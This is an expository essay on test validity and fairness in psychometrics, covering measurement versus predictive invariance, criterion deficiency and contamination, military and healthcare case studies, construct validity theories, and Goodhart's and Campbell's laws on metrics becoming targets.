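Comparing correlations is a poor way to check whether a test works the same way in two groups, because range restriction alone can make the correlations differ. Psychologists therefore check two other properties. A test has measurement invariance if people with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of scores regardless of group, and predictive invariance if people with the same score have the same expected value on the criterion regardless of group.

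The psychometrician Roger Millsap showed in 1997 that a test usually can't meet both requirements when the groups differ in their average level of the trait, even though the two sound almost the same.

Suppose that every score is the person's trait level plus random error, and that the error behaves the same way in groups A and B, so the test measures everyone in the same way. Within each group, scores have a standard deviation of 1 and a reliability of .8. The average trait level is 0 in group A and 1 in group B.

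Since 80% of the variation in scores within a group comes from the trait, the best estimate of a person's trait level lies 80% of the way from the group's average to the person's score:

expected trait = group average + .8 × (score − group average)
= .8 × score + .2 × group average.

For someone who scores 1, the expected trait is .8 in group A and 1.0 in group B. The gap is .2 at every score, because it equals (1 − reliability) × the difference between the group averages. A score of 1 is high for group A, so good luck probably contributed to it, but it is average for group B, where good and bad luck are equally likely.

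If performance depends on the trait in the same way in both groups, there will be a gap in performance too. A single regression line for both groups will then overpredict performance in group A and underpredict it in group B, even though the test measures the trait without bias.

A test developer could close the gap by changing the test so that members of group B score .25 higher than equally able members of group A. Equal scores would then predict equal trait levels, since .8 × .25 cancels the .2 gap. But the test would give extra points to the group that was already ahead.

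### What counts as fair

People who put measurement first consider a test fair if equally able people get the same scores on average. By that standard the original test is fair and the altered one is not. People who put prediction first consider a test fair if people with the same score go on to perform equally well on average. By that standard the original test gives group A scores that are too high, because its members will on average do worse than members of group B with the same scores.

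A selector who cares only about prediction could instead keep the test unchanged and use group membership as another predictor. In the example, this means setting the pass mark .25 higher for group A. Two people with the same score could then get different results because of their group, which many people would consider the clearest kind of unfairness.

Even with one pass mark for everyone, a test that measures two groups identically will generally make mistakes at different rates in each, as Denny Borsboom and colleagues pointed out in 2008. If people are qualified at a trait level of 1 or more, the pass mark is also 1, and the distributions are normal, the test might pass 85% of the qualified people in group B but only 78% of those in group A, because a larger share of the qualified people in group A are just above the line. Qualified people in group A could correctly complain that they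 are more likely to be wrongly rejected. An employer could reply, also correctly, that 85% of the people who pass from group B are qualified, compared with 64% of those from group A.

The result also changes how to read studies of bias. A test that measures two groups identically but contains random error will predict better performance for the lower-scoring group than its members go on to achieve. This pattern alone therefore does not show that the test favours that group. If researchers instead find that equal scores go with equal performance, the higher-scoring group's scores may overstate its ability.

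### When the conflict disappears

The gap is the product of two numbers, so it is zero if either number is zero. If the groups have the same average trait level, equal scores in the example predict equal trait levels, however much random error the test has. If the test has no random error, the score gives the trait level exactly, and knowing someone's group doesn't improve the prediction.

A more reliable test narrows the gap. If the group averages are one standard deviation apart, raising the reliability from .8 to .95 cuts the gap from .2 to .05. If the averages are only 0.3 standard deviations apart, the gap is .06 even at a reliability of .8. For many practical purposes, a gap that small would not matter.

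The gap in the criterion can also close by coincidence, because job performance depends on things that an ability test doesn't measure, such as effort. If group A worked just enough harder to offset the gap, its members would perform as well as members of group B with the same scores. The gap would be wider than the formula implies if group A worked less hard.

Predictions alone can't show whether a test measures two groups in the same way, and there is more doubt when the second group is machines. An investigator also has to look at individual questions. If people from the two groups do equally well on the rest of the test but one group does much worse on one question, that question may be measuring something other than the trait.

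## The problem of what to check a proxy against

The Army Air Forces' aptitude score predicted who would graduate from flight school, and the Navy had its own tests for the same purpose. In 1943, Navy psychologists under Captain John Jenkins began studying whether such tests also identified good combat pilots. They interviewed pilots in the Pacific, then asked 2,872 experienced pilots to name other men. Carrier pilots, for example, had to name two men they would gladly accompany as wingman and two they would not want as their own wingman.

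According to the National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), none of the tests that predicted success in training predicted these nominations to any marked degree. Perhaps flight school and combat call for different skills. But the nominations may also have been a poor record of combat skill, since 60% of the men named received only one nomination. Range restriction would also have hidden part of any relation. Nobody had a better record of combat skill to help decide between these explanations.

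Computing a validity coefficient requires a recorded outcome for each person, such as a grade, a rating or a sales total. A claim that a test predicts well is therefore always a claim that it predicts some such record. The record is usually another proxy for something the selector cares about more.

### The ultimate criterion and its substitutes

In 1949 Thorndike, who had worked on the wartime pilot tests, called the distant goal the ultimate criterion, which he defined as "the complete final goal of a particular type of selection or training". For a fighter pilot, it might be everything the pilot contributes to the air force over a whole career, which nobody could fully record.

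Selectors therefore use substitutes. An immediate criterion, such as passing primary training, is available soon after selection. An intermediate criterion, such as an instructor's grades in mock dogfights, comes later. Later criteria usually resemble the goal more closely, but they take longer to collect and cover fewer people, because some have left by then.

Most investigators have settled for checking proxies against whatever was easy to get, which outside the military has usually meant supervisors' ratings. The psychologist Rains Wallace complained in 1965 that the profession concentrated on criteria that were "predictable rather than appropriate".

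### Deficiency, contamination and unreliability

A criterion is deficient if it leaves out part of the performance that matters, and contaminated if it reflects things other than that performance. Training grades can have both faults. If a course tests trainee mechanics only on paper, its grades leave out how well they handle tools and may reward verbal ability more than the job does. Even sales figures can have both faults. Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, notes that critics have faulted such records for covering only part of the job and for depending on working conditions outside the worker's control.

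An unreliable criterion, one with a lot of random error, tends to make a test look less predictive than it is. Contamination and deficiency can distort the result in either direction. If an entrance test and a course exam both reward fast reading, the test will predict the exam partly for that reason, even if the job involves no reading. But if trainees are assigned by chance to lenient or strict instructors, the contamination only adds noise. A deficient criterion, which leaves out part of the job, makes a test look worse if the test would have predicted that part, and better if it would not have. An employer comparing two tests against a faulty criterion can therefore choose the wrong one.

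### Correcting for random error

Investigators can correct for unreliability with a formula that Charles Spearman published in 1904, the correction for attenuation. Suppose each score is a true score plus random error, and the errors are unrelated to the true scores and to each other. The errors then add nothing, on average, to the covariance between the two measures, but they do widen the spread of each. Reliability is the share of the variance that is not error, so the standard deviation of the true scores is √reliability times that of the observed scores. Dividing the same covariance by these smaller standard deviations gives

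correlation without random error = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other).

In the 1980s the US Navy gave machinist's mates, who run ships' engines, a written test of job knowledge and a practical test of the same job. Among those who worked in engine rooms, the two scores correlated .43. The practical test had a reliability of .72, and the National Research Council assumed .85 for the written one. Correcting for the unreliability of both tests raises the correlation to .55 (.43 ÷ √(.72 × .85)). Even without random error, the two tests would have ranked the sailors quite differently.

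A psychologist studying how ability relates to performance should correct for error in both measures, but an employer should correct only for error in the criterion, the measure of performance. The employer has to select people by their test scores, errors included, but wants to predict their actual performance rather than an error-prone rating of it. Hunter corrected for error in supervisors' ratings on this basis.

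The formula can give too high a figure. If the same irrelevant factor affects both scores, their errors are not independent, and the correction enlarges an already inflated correlation. The formula also needs an accurate estimate of reliability. Johnson (1950) pointed out that two versions of a test may disagree because they measure slightly different things. Treating that disagreement as random error makes the estimated reliability too low and the corrected correlation too high. The same could happen with supervisors' ratings if two supervisors disagree because they have seen different parts of a person's work.

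The correction for unreliability also doesn't address deficiency or consistent bias. If supervisors always favour talkative workers, their ratings can be highly reliable, and the corrected coefficient estimates how well a test would predict perfectly reliable ratings with the same bias.

### Testing soldiers at their jobs

In 1980 the US Department of Defense told Congress that it had been mis-scoring its enlistment exam, the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery, since 1976. The error had inflated low scores, so the services had enlisted about 250,000 people they would normally have rejected. Congress wanted to know how well these people were doing their jobs. The department could not say, because the services had mostly checked the exam against training grades.

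The department responded with the Job Performance Measurement project, which tested more than 15,000 troops in about 30 jobs. Its designers chose hands-on tests as the main criterion. Troops carried out parts of their own job while an examiner watched. For each job, researchers cut a list of 300 to 400 tasks to about 15, such as changing a tyre or dismantling a mine, and divided each task into steps that the examiner could mark as passed or failed.

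The Marine Corps set up 14 stations for its riflemen, half indoors and half in the field. Each man spent up to 30 minutes at a station, where he could not see or hear the others. Examiners who had been supervisors had to resist the habit of correcting mistakes. The tests were meant to show whether people could do a task, and deliberately did not measure whether they usually made the effort to do it.

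The exam predicted this kind of performance. Its general ability score correlated positively with hands-on scores in all 23 jobs with results, with correlations from .10 to .49. The median was .26, or .38 after correction for range restriction. In 13 Army and Marine Corps jobs, combinations of subtests chosen for each job predicted performance slightly better than the general score, with a median correlation of .50 against .46 after the same correction. On average, troops who scored in the top band of the exam performed slightly better in their first year than those in the lowest band after more than three years.

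The project also tried cheaper measures that might replace the hands-on tests. In nine Army jobs, they agreed with the hands-on scores to very different degrees:

| Measure | Correlation with hands-on score |
|---|---|
| Written test of job knowledge | .35 to .57 |
| Written test of what the training school taught | .14 to .58 |
| Ratings of job performance | .18 to .28 |

The low figures for ratings matter outside the army too, because so much research on hiring tests relies on ratings. Ratings may reflect effort and discipline, which the hands-on tests left out, so the low figures do not show that ratings are worthless. But an employer may reach a different conclusion about a test depending on whether they check it against ratings or hands-on performance.

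The written knowledge tests had a different fault. In all 13 jobs where researchers made the comparison, the enlistment exam predicted job knowledge better than it predicted hands-on performance. The exam and the knowledge tests were both multiple-choice, so skill at taking such tests probably raised the correlation. Differences between groups fit this explanation. Black troops averaged .85 standard deviations below non-minority troops on the general ability score and .78 below on job knowledge, but only .36 below on the hands-on tests. The gap between groups normally narrows somewhat when a test predicts imperfectly, but the gap on the knowledge tests was about twice the hands-on gap. The National Research Council warns that the data on minority troops were thin.

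Even the hands-on score depended on a judgement about what matters in a job. Among Marine riflemen, the exam's general technical score correlated .51 with land navigation but only .13 with live rifle fire. Random error explains little of this difference, since correcting for the reliability of the two tasks (.73 and .45) gives correlations of .60 and .19. The exam would therefore have looked like a better predictor if the experts who set the weights had given more weight to navigation and less to shooting.

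A committee of the National Research council, part of the US National Academies, assessed the project. It concluded that the exam predicted performance well enough to justify its use, but only modestly, so the services should look for further predictors. The committee was impressed that the choice of examiner had almost no effect on scores, but the choice of tasks had a good deal, and 15 or so tasks were too few for a really stable score. Experts had picked most of the tasks, which made it hard to generalise from them to the whole job, so the committee would have preferred to draw tasks at random from each category.

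It also objected that the researchers had designed the tests to rank people against each other, and a soldier's rank does not show whether the soldier is competent. The project showed that troops with higher exam scores tended to do better work, but scores on its own tests could not directly show how many troops were good enough, which was much of what Congress wanted to know.

### Predicting the cost of care instead of the need for it

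Many American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose which patients with complex illnesses get extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for extra help if they scored at or above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

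The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict what each patient's care would cost the following year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. At the median score, care the following year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. In ability-testing terms, the score came close to predictive invariance, with cost as the criterion.

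The algorithm's scores were not equally accurate for Black and White patients when checked against health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, against 3.8 for White patients. At equal scores they also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an algorithm that predicted cost accurately was bound to underestimate how ill they were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes for the lower costs, including barriers to getting care, distrust of the health system and how doctors treat Black patients.

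To measure the effect on admission to the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the next two patients to be swapped were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors' decisions corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each band of scores.

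The researchers then trained three new algorithms in the same way on the hospital's own data, changing only the outcome to predict. The table describes the patients each one placed in the top 3%:

| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
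| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three were reasonably good at finding both expensive and ill patients, so a developer looking only at overall accuracy might have seen little reason to prefer one. But the choice of outcome nearly doubled the share of Black patients.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. Working with the researchers, the manufacturer kept the same data and training process but replaced future cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758, an 84% reduction.

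Cost was a bad criterion for deciding who most needed help. Choosing it still made some sense, since one aim of such programmes is to save money, and an insurer setting a budget would want to predict cost.

### Must something be measured directly at the end?

A count of chronic conditions is a proxy too. Patients who rarely see a doctor may have fewer diagnoses on record as well as lower costs, so the count could also understate how ill Black patients were. Blood tests pointed in the same direction as the diagnoses, but a hospital has results only for patients it has tested.

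Critics of the predictive view can make a regress argument. We check a test against a criterion, but the criterion is also a proxy, so we need a further criterion to check it against, and so on. Since the chain can't go on for ever, it must end in something that someone has measured directly, and every prediction along the way depends on that measurement. According to Gottfredson, the practical difficulty is that we can check a predictor against a criterion but generally have no such standard for the criterion itself.

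Sometimes the chain ends quickly because the selector wants the recorded outcome for its own sake. Failed trainees cost an air force money, so it has reason to predict who will complete training even if completion doesn't predict performance in combat. The record still has to be accurate, but counting graduates is easy and requires no theory of flying ability.

When the selector wants something nobody can count, several imperfect criteria can check one another. Suppose an employer has three measures of mechanics' skill: a written test, a supervisor's rating and a short hands-on test. If they have nothing in common except skill, the correlation between any two is the product of their correlations with skill. For the written test, this gives

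(correlation with skill)² = r(written, rating) × r(written, hands-on) ÷ r(rating, hands-on).

If the three correlations on the right are .42, .35 and .30, the result is .49, and its square root, .70, is the written test's correlation with skill. The same method gives .60 for the rating and .50 for the hands-on test. The best weighted sum of the three would correlate about .81 with skill, more than any one alone. The employer has learned all this without observing skill directly, so the regress argument is wrong to claim that the chain must end in a direct measurement.

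The calculation depends on the errors being independent. If articulate mechanics do better on the written test and also impress their supervisor, the correlation between those two measures might rise from .42 to .62. The employer would then calculate .85 for the written test, .73 for the rating and .41 for the hands-on test. This overrates the two contaminated measures and underrates the hands-on test, the only uncontaminated one. The employer could not detect the error from the three correlations, because they fit these wrong values exactly as well as they would fit correct ones.

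A fourth measure with independent errors would expose the problem, because the employer could then calculate each figure in several ways and get different answers. More measures do not help if they all share the same fault. The textbook chapter *Evaluating Criterion* warns that systematic bias can persist across repeated measurements of performance and inflate validity coefficients. For example, total costs, hospital costs and numbers of appointments would all make a patient who cannot get care look healthier. Checking one AI benchmark against another with similar questions carries the same risk, which is one reason to look for criteria outside the benchmarks.

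Independent errors are still not enough if every measure leaves out the same thing. A hands-on test, a knowledge test and an interview might agree closely about what soldiers can do without showing whether they do it on an ordinary day. Gottfredson treats validating a criterion as testing two hypotheses, one about what the measure captures and the other about whether that serves the organisation's goals. Correlations among the measures are evidence about what they have in common, but the organisation has to decide what it values. An investigator also needs some idea of what causes each score to judge whether the errors are independent.

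## The argument that a test must measure the trait

In the wartime experiment with unselected recruits, a written test of general information about flying predicted success better than any test in which the men handled controls. Knowing facts about aviation does little to help anyone land an aeroplane, and the men can't have learned the facts by flying, because they couldn't yet fly. One plausible explanation is that some recruits had been keen on aircraft for years, so they had read about them, which raised their scores, and later worked harder at learning to fly.

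If so, interest in flying is a common cause of the test score and the outcome, and neither of those causes the other. Such a test is fine for someone who wants only prediction, but someone who wants measurement would object that it doesn't measure flying skill at all, however well it predicts. Because the test predicts the outcome without measuring the skill, it is a good case for trying out each theory of validity.

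### A predictor that works through a common cause

Suppose that interest correlates .7 with both the test score and flying skill, and that nothing else links score and skill. The correlation between score and skill is then .7 × .7 = .49, close to the .46 between the real test and success in training. A service that took the top 10% of scorers would get men whose flying skill averaged 0.86 standard deviations above the mean for all applicants. A test that measured flying skill itself, and also correlated .49 with it, would give the service the same gain.

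The two tests would differ in other ways. Among men who are equally interested, scores on the information test have no relation to flying skill. The test also predicts well only while interest is the main reason some men know the facts and others don't. If schools began teaching every boy the same facts, the correlation between interest and score might fall from .7 to .2. The correlation between score and flying skill would then fall from .49 to .14, even though nobody's flying skill had changed.

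An investigator could look for a common cause by comparing men with the same level of interest, but would need a questionnaire to identify them. If the questionnaire measures only interest and has a reliability of .8, the information test will still correlate .16 with flying skill among men with equal questionnaire scores. The investigator might wrongly conclude that the information test also measures a little flying skill.

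### Traits that have no criterion

In *Objective Tests as Instruments of Psychological Theory* (1957), the psychologist Jane Loevinger complained that predictive validity is ad hoc. A validity coefficient applies to one test and one criterion, so anyone who needs to predict something else has to start again. She compared this kind of knowledge to rules for boiling an egg, which contribute nothing to chemistry, and thought that practitioners face few decisions that routine. She concluded that, from a scientific point of view, construct validity is the whole of validity.

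The information test illustrates her point. We can't tell from its correlation with success in pilot training whether it would predict anything else. But someone who knew that it worked because it reflected interest in flying could guess that it would also predict who volunteers for extra flights and would be little use for choosing cooks.

For traits with no accepted criterion, Cronbach and Meehl proposed using a theory instead. They called it a nomological network, meaning an interlocking system of laws. The laws can connect observable things to each other, traits to observable things, or traits to each other. A trait gets its meaning from the laws it appears in, and at least some of the network's laws must involve observations. To validate a test, an investigator assumes that it measures the trait, works out from the network what else should then be true, and checks whether it is.

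The network also explains how two quite different procedures can measure the same thing. No thermometer works both in a room and on the sun, but physicists speak of temperature in both places because their theory links the two procedures to one quantity.

One of Cronbach and Meehl's examples is the "psychopathic deviate" scale of a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. Its developers built it by comparing hospital patients diagnosed as psychopathic with other people. Later researchers found high scores among hunters who had carelessly shot someone, school pupils whose classmates thought them irresponsible, and professional actors. Nurses with high scores struck their supervisors as unafraid of mental patients. It would be absurd to define the trait by hunting accidents or acting, and none of these groups alone is the criterion. But according to Cronbach and Meehl, any clinician who knew the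 scale would have guessed all these results, so together they support the idea that it measures a real disposition.

If a prediction fails, either the test or the theory may be at fault, and the investigator has some freedom to choose which to change. Cronbach and Meehl therefore required a public chain of reasoning, and held that nobody could maintain a claim about a test after repeated failures. They also treated construct validity as a matter of degree. Suppose a test of creativity correlates .40 with arithmetic knowledge, which by definition has nothing to do with creativity. Then at least 16% of the test's reliable variation (.40 squared) is irrelevant. If the test also correlates .60 with solving practical puzzles in a laboratory, creativity may account for at least 36% of the variation. The true share would then lie between 36% and 84%, and more studies would narrow the range.

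The network can reveal a common cause. If the information test measures aptitude for flying, high scorers should learn to fly faster than equally keen low scorers. If it measures interest, mechanics who love aircraft but fly badly should score as high as good pilots. Testing such mechanics would settle the question, but a researcher has to think of doing so.

Borsboom and colleagues make the more basic objection that psychology has hardly any networks tight enough to pick out one trait. If all we know about intelligence is that it correlates positively with general knowledge and negatively with criminal behaviour, then conscientiousness or a comfortable upbringing might also fit that description. A few correlations in the right direction would support all three interpretations equally.

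### Agreement between different methods

Two written tests may agree only because both reward fast readers. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) treated every test as a combination of a trait and a method, and recommended measuring at least two traits by at least two methods each. Measures of one trait by different methods should agree, which they called convergent validity, and measures of different traits should not agree too closely, which is discriminant validity.

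One of their examples comes from a study of 57 people's attitudes to their fathers, their bosses and their peers. The investigators measured each attitude once by interview and once with a check-list of descriptive traits:

| | Father, interview | Boss, interview | Peers, interview | Father, check-list | Boss, check-list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boss, interview | .64 | | | | |
| Peers, interview | .65 | .76 | | | |
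| Father, check-list | **.40** | .08 | .09 | | |
| Boss, check-list | .19 | **−.10** | −.03 | .23 | |
| Peers, check-list | .27 | .11 | **.23** | .21 | .45 |

Each figure in bold is the correlation between the two methods' measurements of the same attitude. Campbell and Fiske first ask whether these correlations are clearly above zero. The correlation for fathers is clearly above zero, the one for peers is doubtful, and the one for bosses is slightly negative.

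Next, each bold figure should be higher than the figures in its row and column that share neither attitude nor method. For fathers, .40 is higher than .08, .09, .19 and .27. For peers, .23 is lower than .27, the correlation between the check-list on peers and the interview about fathers.

A stricter requirement is that two measures of the same attitude by different methods should correlate more highly than measures of two different attitudes by the same method. Even the attitude to fathers fails this in the interview, where it correlates .64 and .65 with the other two attitudes. Finally, the attitudes should relate in the same pattern within and across methods, but attitudes to bosses and peers are the most closely related pair within each method and the least related across methods.

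An investigator who had used only the interview might have taken the .64 correlation between attitudes to fathers and to bosses as proof of a general attitude to authority. When the two attitudes are measured by different methods, they correlate only .08 and .19. These smaller figures call for some caution, because with 57 people each correlation is uncertain by roughly .25 either way, and the check-list had reliabilities of only .24 to .55. But chance would not easily explain why the attitudes all looked so closely related in the interview.

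Campbell and Fiske repeatedly found tests that failed to distinguish the trait they were meant to measure from other traits. In a study of rats on an activity wheel, the measures of hunger and thirst correlated .87, about as highly as each did with a repeat of itself. Three parts of a test of "social intelligence" correlated .23 to .31 with one another, but .29 to .40 with parts of a general mental test that had a different format. These results therefore gave no evidence that the social test measured a distinct trait.

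In the simplified pilot case, the information test would correlate .63 with the interest questionnaire and at most .49 with any measure of flying skill, so it would fail as a measure of that skill. But an investigator who included arithmetic in the matrix instead of interest might well have accepted it. Investigators can use the matrix to rule out only the rival traits they include in it. Researchers now often fit statistical models to such data. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* notes that the calculations may fail to reach a solution and that the line between trait and method is often unclear, and it proposes a simpler extension of the original method.

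### Causes instead of correlations

Borsboom and colleagues think that all this work on correlations confuses validity with the evidence for it. For them, a test is valid if the trait exists and causes differences in the scores, whether or not anyone has found this out. They don't need to claim that John's intelligence caused John's score, only that differences in intelligence between people cause differences in their scores.

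A correlation is not enough for validity in this sense. Height and weight correlate about .80 among people in general, but a bathroom scale doesn't measure height. Even a perfect correlation would not be enough. The loudness of thunder and the brightness of lightning could rise and fall exactly together, because both depend on the size of the electrical discharge and how far away it is, but a microphone would still measure sound, not light. Likewise, the information test doesn't measure flying ability, since making someone a better pilot would not by itself raise their score.

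A test can measure a trait without correlating with it. If every rod in a box is the same length, a ruler still measures their length, but its readings can't correlate with length because neither varies. Range restriction can have a similar effect. Shepard (1993), in *Evaluating Test Validity*, points out that a test of strength may not correlate with performance among firefighters who are all strong enough for the work.

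The correlation between a trait and a test score can also be zero even when the trait varies. Suppose a one-standard-deviation increase in skill raises the score by .3 standard deviations, and the same increase in effort raises it by .6. If older trainees are more skilled but make less effort, skill and effort might correlate −.5. The correlation between skill and score would then be .3 − (.6 × .5) = 0, even though making any trainee more skilled would raise that trainee's score.

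The causal account avoids an awkward result of Guilford's rule that a test is valid for anything it correlates with. Among people, almost everything correlates at least slightly with almost everything else, so by that rule nearly every test is slightly valid for nearly every trait.

But the causal account is too permissive in another way. Interest in flying causes variation in information scores, so the test is valid for interest, which seems right. Reading ability also causes some of the variation, and so perhaps does a father's income, if it paid for magazines. Taken literally, the definition makes the test valid for those too. Borsboom and colleagues can answer that validity concerns only whether a test responds to the trait, and that how well it responds is a separate question of reliability and bias. Some people who accept the causal account also require the effect to be strong enough,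 but that makes validity a matter of degree again.

The condition that the trait must exist is also hard to meet. "Combat skill" might be a single ability that shows up in gunnery, lookout and judgement, or just a convenient name for the three. If it is only a name, it can't cause anything, and no test can be valid for it in this sense. An air force could still add up pilots' scores on three separate tests and use the total to predict which of them will do well.

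Borsboom and colleagues want validation research to study how a trait affects the answers people give, rather than how it relates to other traits. Cronbach and Meehl had already recommended some such work. They cite a study of the US Navy's Relative Movement Test, an aptitude test, which found that it required spatial visualisation and mathematical reasoning. For the information test, an investigator could ask recruits how they came to know each answer. If they mostly mentioned magazines and model aeroplanes, that would be better evidence of what caused the scores than another correlation with flight grades.

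### Valid for selection, invalid as a description

Mainstream test theorists took a different view. In 1971 Cronbach argued that one validates an interpretation of scores rather than the test itself. The American associations for psychology, educational research and educational measurement adopted the same position in their joint *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The 2014 edition defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use.

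Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, gave the fullest version of this view. Messick, a psychologist at the test publisher Educational Testing Service, treated validity as one overall judgement of whether the evidence justifies what people conclude from scores and do with them. A test, like a criterion, can be deficient or contaminated. Messick called deficiency "construct under-representation", as in a driving test without any night driving, and contamination "construct-irrelevant variance". Contamination can make a test too hard for some people, as when a science exam uses difficult English, or too easy, as when a musician in a sight-reading exam already knows the piece.

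Whether a skill is irrelevant to a test depends on what the scores are meant to show. Messick considers a test of subject knowledge that also demands a lot of reading. The reading demand is a problem for anyone who reports the scores as subject knowledge, because poor readers will score lower than their knowledge warrants. But it belongs in the test if the aim is to predict performance on a task that requires both knowledge and reading.

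The same goes for the effect of interest on information test scores. If the air force uses the score to predict who will complete training, interest is relevant because it helps people complete training. If the air force reports the score as flying ability, interest is construct-irrelevant variance. An able recruit who grew up without magazines or an airfield nearby would get a low score and might believe they lacked flying ability.

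Messick also counted the consequences of testing as evidence about validity, but he held that harm to a group counts against a test's validity only when it comes from something the test leaves out or wrongly includes. Otherwise the harm is a question of social policy. Some measurement specialists objected that including values and consequences overloads the concept of validity. Messick replied that the concept already involved values, since labels such as "intelligence" or "competence" imply a judgement about people.

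Critics of this broad approach complained that it gave testers an endless list of things to investigate. In 1992 the measurement theorist Michael Kane proposed that testers write out the argument from score to decision, then look for evidence where it is weakest. Kane's example was a test that places students in calculus or remedial algebra. The argument assumes, among other things, that calculus requires the algebra skills on the test, that students would get similar scores on a different set of questions, and that the remedial course helps weak students. Messick considered Kane's method helpful but warned that a tester can leave out a step. In Kane's example, nobody had checked whether a single total score was appropriate, even though such a score lets a student make up for weakness in one algebra skill with strength in another.

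Under Kane's approach, the two uses of the information test need different justifications. To justify using it for selection, the air force has to show that scores predict completion among the kind of people who apply, that completion is worth predicting, and that the relation will last. None of these claims is about flying skill. To justify telling a recruit that a low score means poor flying ability, the air force has to show that the score reflects flying ability, which is false in the common-cause case. The test is therefore valid for selection but not as a description of flying ability. Borsboom and colleagues would accept both practical conclusions, but they would say that the test predicts well and reserve the word "valid" for measurement.

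Causes matter even when a test is used for selection, because the relation between the test and performance has to last. Shepard takes an example from the psychologist Robert Guion, in which arm length predicts how fast people pack goods on an assembly line because of how far they sit from the materials. An employer could gain by hiring people with long arms, but only as long as the chairs stayed where they were. An employer who knew the cause would also see that moving the chairs is better than testing arms.

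Even a lasting correlation between test scores and later performance may not justify how a test is used. Some American schools used readiness tests to decide which children should wait a year before starting regular kindergarten. Such a test may correctly predict which children would struggle, but that correlation can't show that the extra year helps them. Shepard argues that schools need evidence of this too, and the existing comparisons found no academic benefit and some emotional harm.

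### Whether construct validation delivers measurement

Some philosophers doubt that construct validation, as psychologists practise it, shows that a test measures anything. In *Is Construct Validation Valid?*, Alexandrova and Haybron (2016) examine well-being questionnaires and object that psychologists collect correlations and avoid theory. They accept the basic idea of construct validation, in which investigators adjust a concept and its measure to each other until both fit the evidence. Philosophers have described the history of temperature measurement in much the same way.

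One difficulty is that well-being correlates with so many things that almost any pattern looks plausible. People commonly believe both that money buys happiness and that it doesn't. In data from a global survey, people's overall ratings of their lives were more closely related to material prosperity, while their reported feelings were more closely related to things like being treated with respect and having friends to count on. Both measures pass the usual statistical checks, but those checks can't show which is the better measure of well-being, because that depends on what well-being is.

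Another difficulty is that developers may choose what goes into a test on statistical grounds. A popular questionnaire called PANAS asks people how far 20 words describe their mood. It includes "attentive" and "alert" but not joy, sadness or anxiety. Its developers started with a long list of English mood words and cut it down by factor analysis, a technique that finds groups of answers that tend to go together. They kept words that were statistically useful, whether or not those feelings matter much to a happy life. Alexandrova and Haybron propose that a measure should also have normative validity, meaning that it must reflect what is important about the thing it is supposed to measure.

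Defenders of construct validation can reply that the criticism is aimed at how psychologists apply the method, so they could meet it by using more theory. A construct can also start out vague and improve as people test it. Cronbach and Meehl point out that psychologists first valued Binet's intelligence test because it agreed with teachers' opinions, but later trusted the test over the teachers when the two disagreed. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* recommends that psychologists go further and give up nomological networks, judging theories instead by how well they explain the evidence. That would suit the information test, where interest, not flying skill, explains the mechanics' high scores.

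These replies work less well when people disagree about what the trait should include. Psychologists can't settle by experiment whether life satisfaction matters more than joy, and Alexandrova and Haybron admit that philosophers disagree about it too. The problem seems smaller for abilities, but it still arises. One test might predict how many aircraft a pilot shoots down, and another how many wingmen the pilot brings home. Both could correlate as expected with everything else known about good pilots, and an air force would still have to decide which it meant by combat skill.

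## What happens when people train for the test or act on its score

The Army Air Forces' wartime test of facts about flying predicted success in training among people who had little reason to learn those facts except interest. If the Army Air Forces had announced that the test would decide who got to fly, a recruit with no interest in aircraft could have learned the facts from a book in two weeks, raising their score without improving their flying. Once people have another reason to learn the facts, the correlation between scores and success in training can shrink or disappear, however large the sample behind it.

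### Watching a score and changing it

Arrows drawn from cause to effect make the problem easier to see. If skill causes the score, the diagram is

skill → score

and if interest causes both, it is

score ← interest → skill.

Both arrangements produce a correlation between score and skill, but interventions have different effects in each. In the first, flying lessons raise a recruit's score by raising the recruit's skill. In the second, lessons improve skill without changing the score, and teaching recruits the facts on the test raises only their score.

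A test can satisfy the causal account of validity, on which differences in the trait must cause differences in scores, and still be easy to game. Real scores have several causes, and some of them are cheaper to change than the trait:

skill → score ← coaching.

None of these diagrams has an arrow from the score to the skill, so whether people become more skilled while raising their scores depends on how they raise them. If everyone has always had about the same amount of coaching, the observed correlation already reflects its effect. Problems usually start when the score begins to matter and the amount of coaching changes, because the earlier correlation may no longer hold.

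### Goodhart's law and its variants

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's law is better known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Donald Campbell, who had devised the multitrait-multimethod matrix with Fiske, proposed a similar law for social statistics. Campbell's law says that the more people use such a statistic to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. It goes further than Goodhart's law because it also covers harm to the process itself, as when a school drops history to make room for tested subjects.

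*Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) gives an example from colonial Hanoi, where the French authorities paid a bounty for rat tails. Rat catchers cut off the tails and let the rats go so that they could produce more rats with tails.

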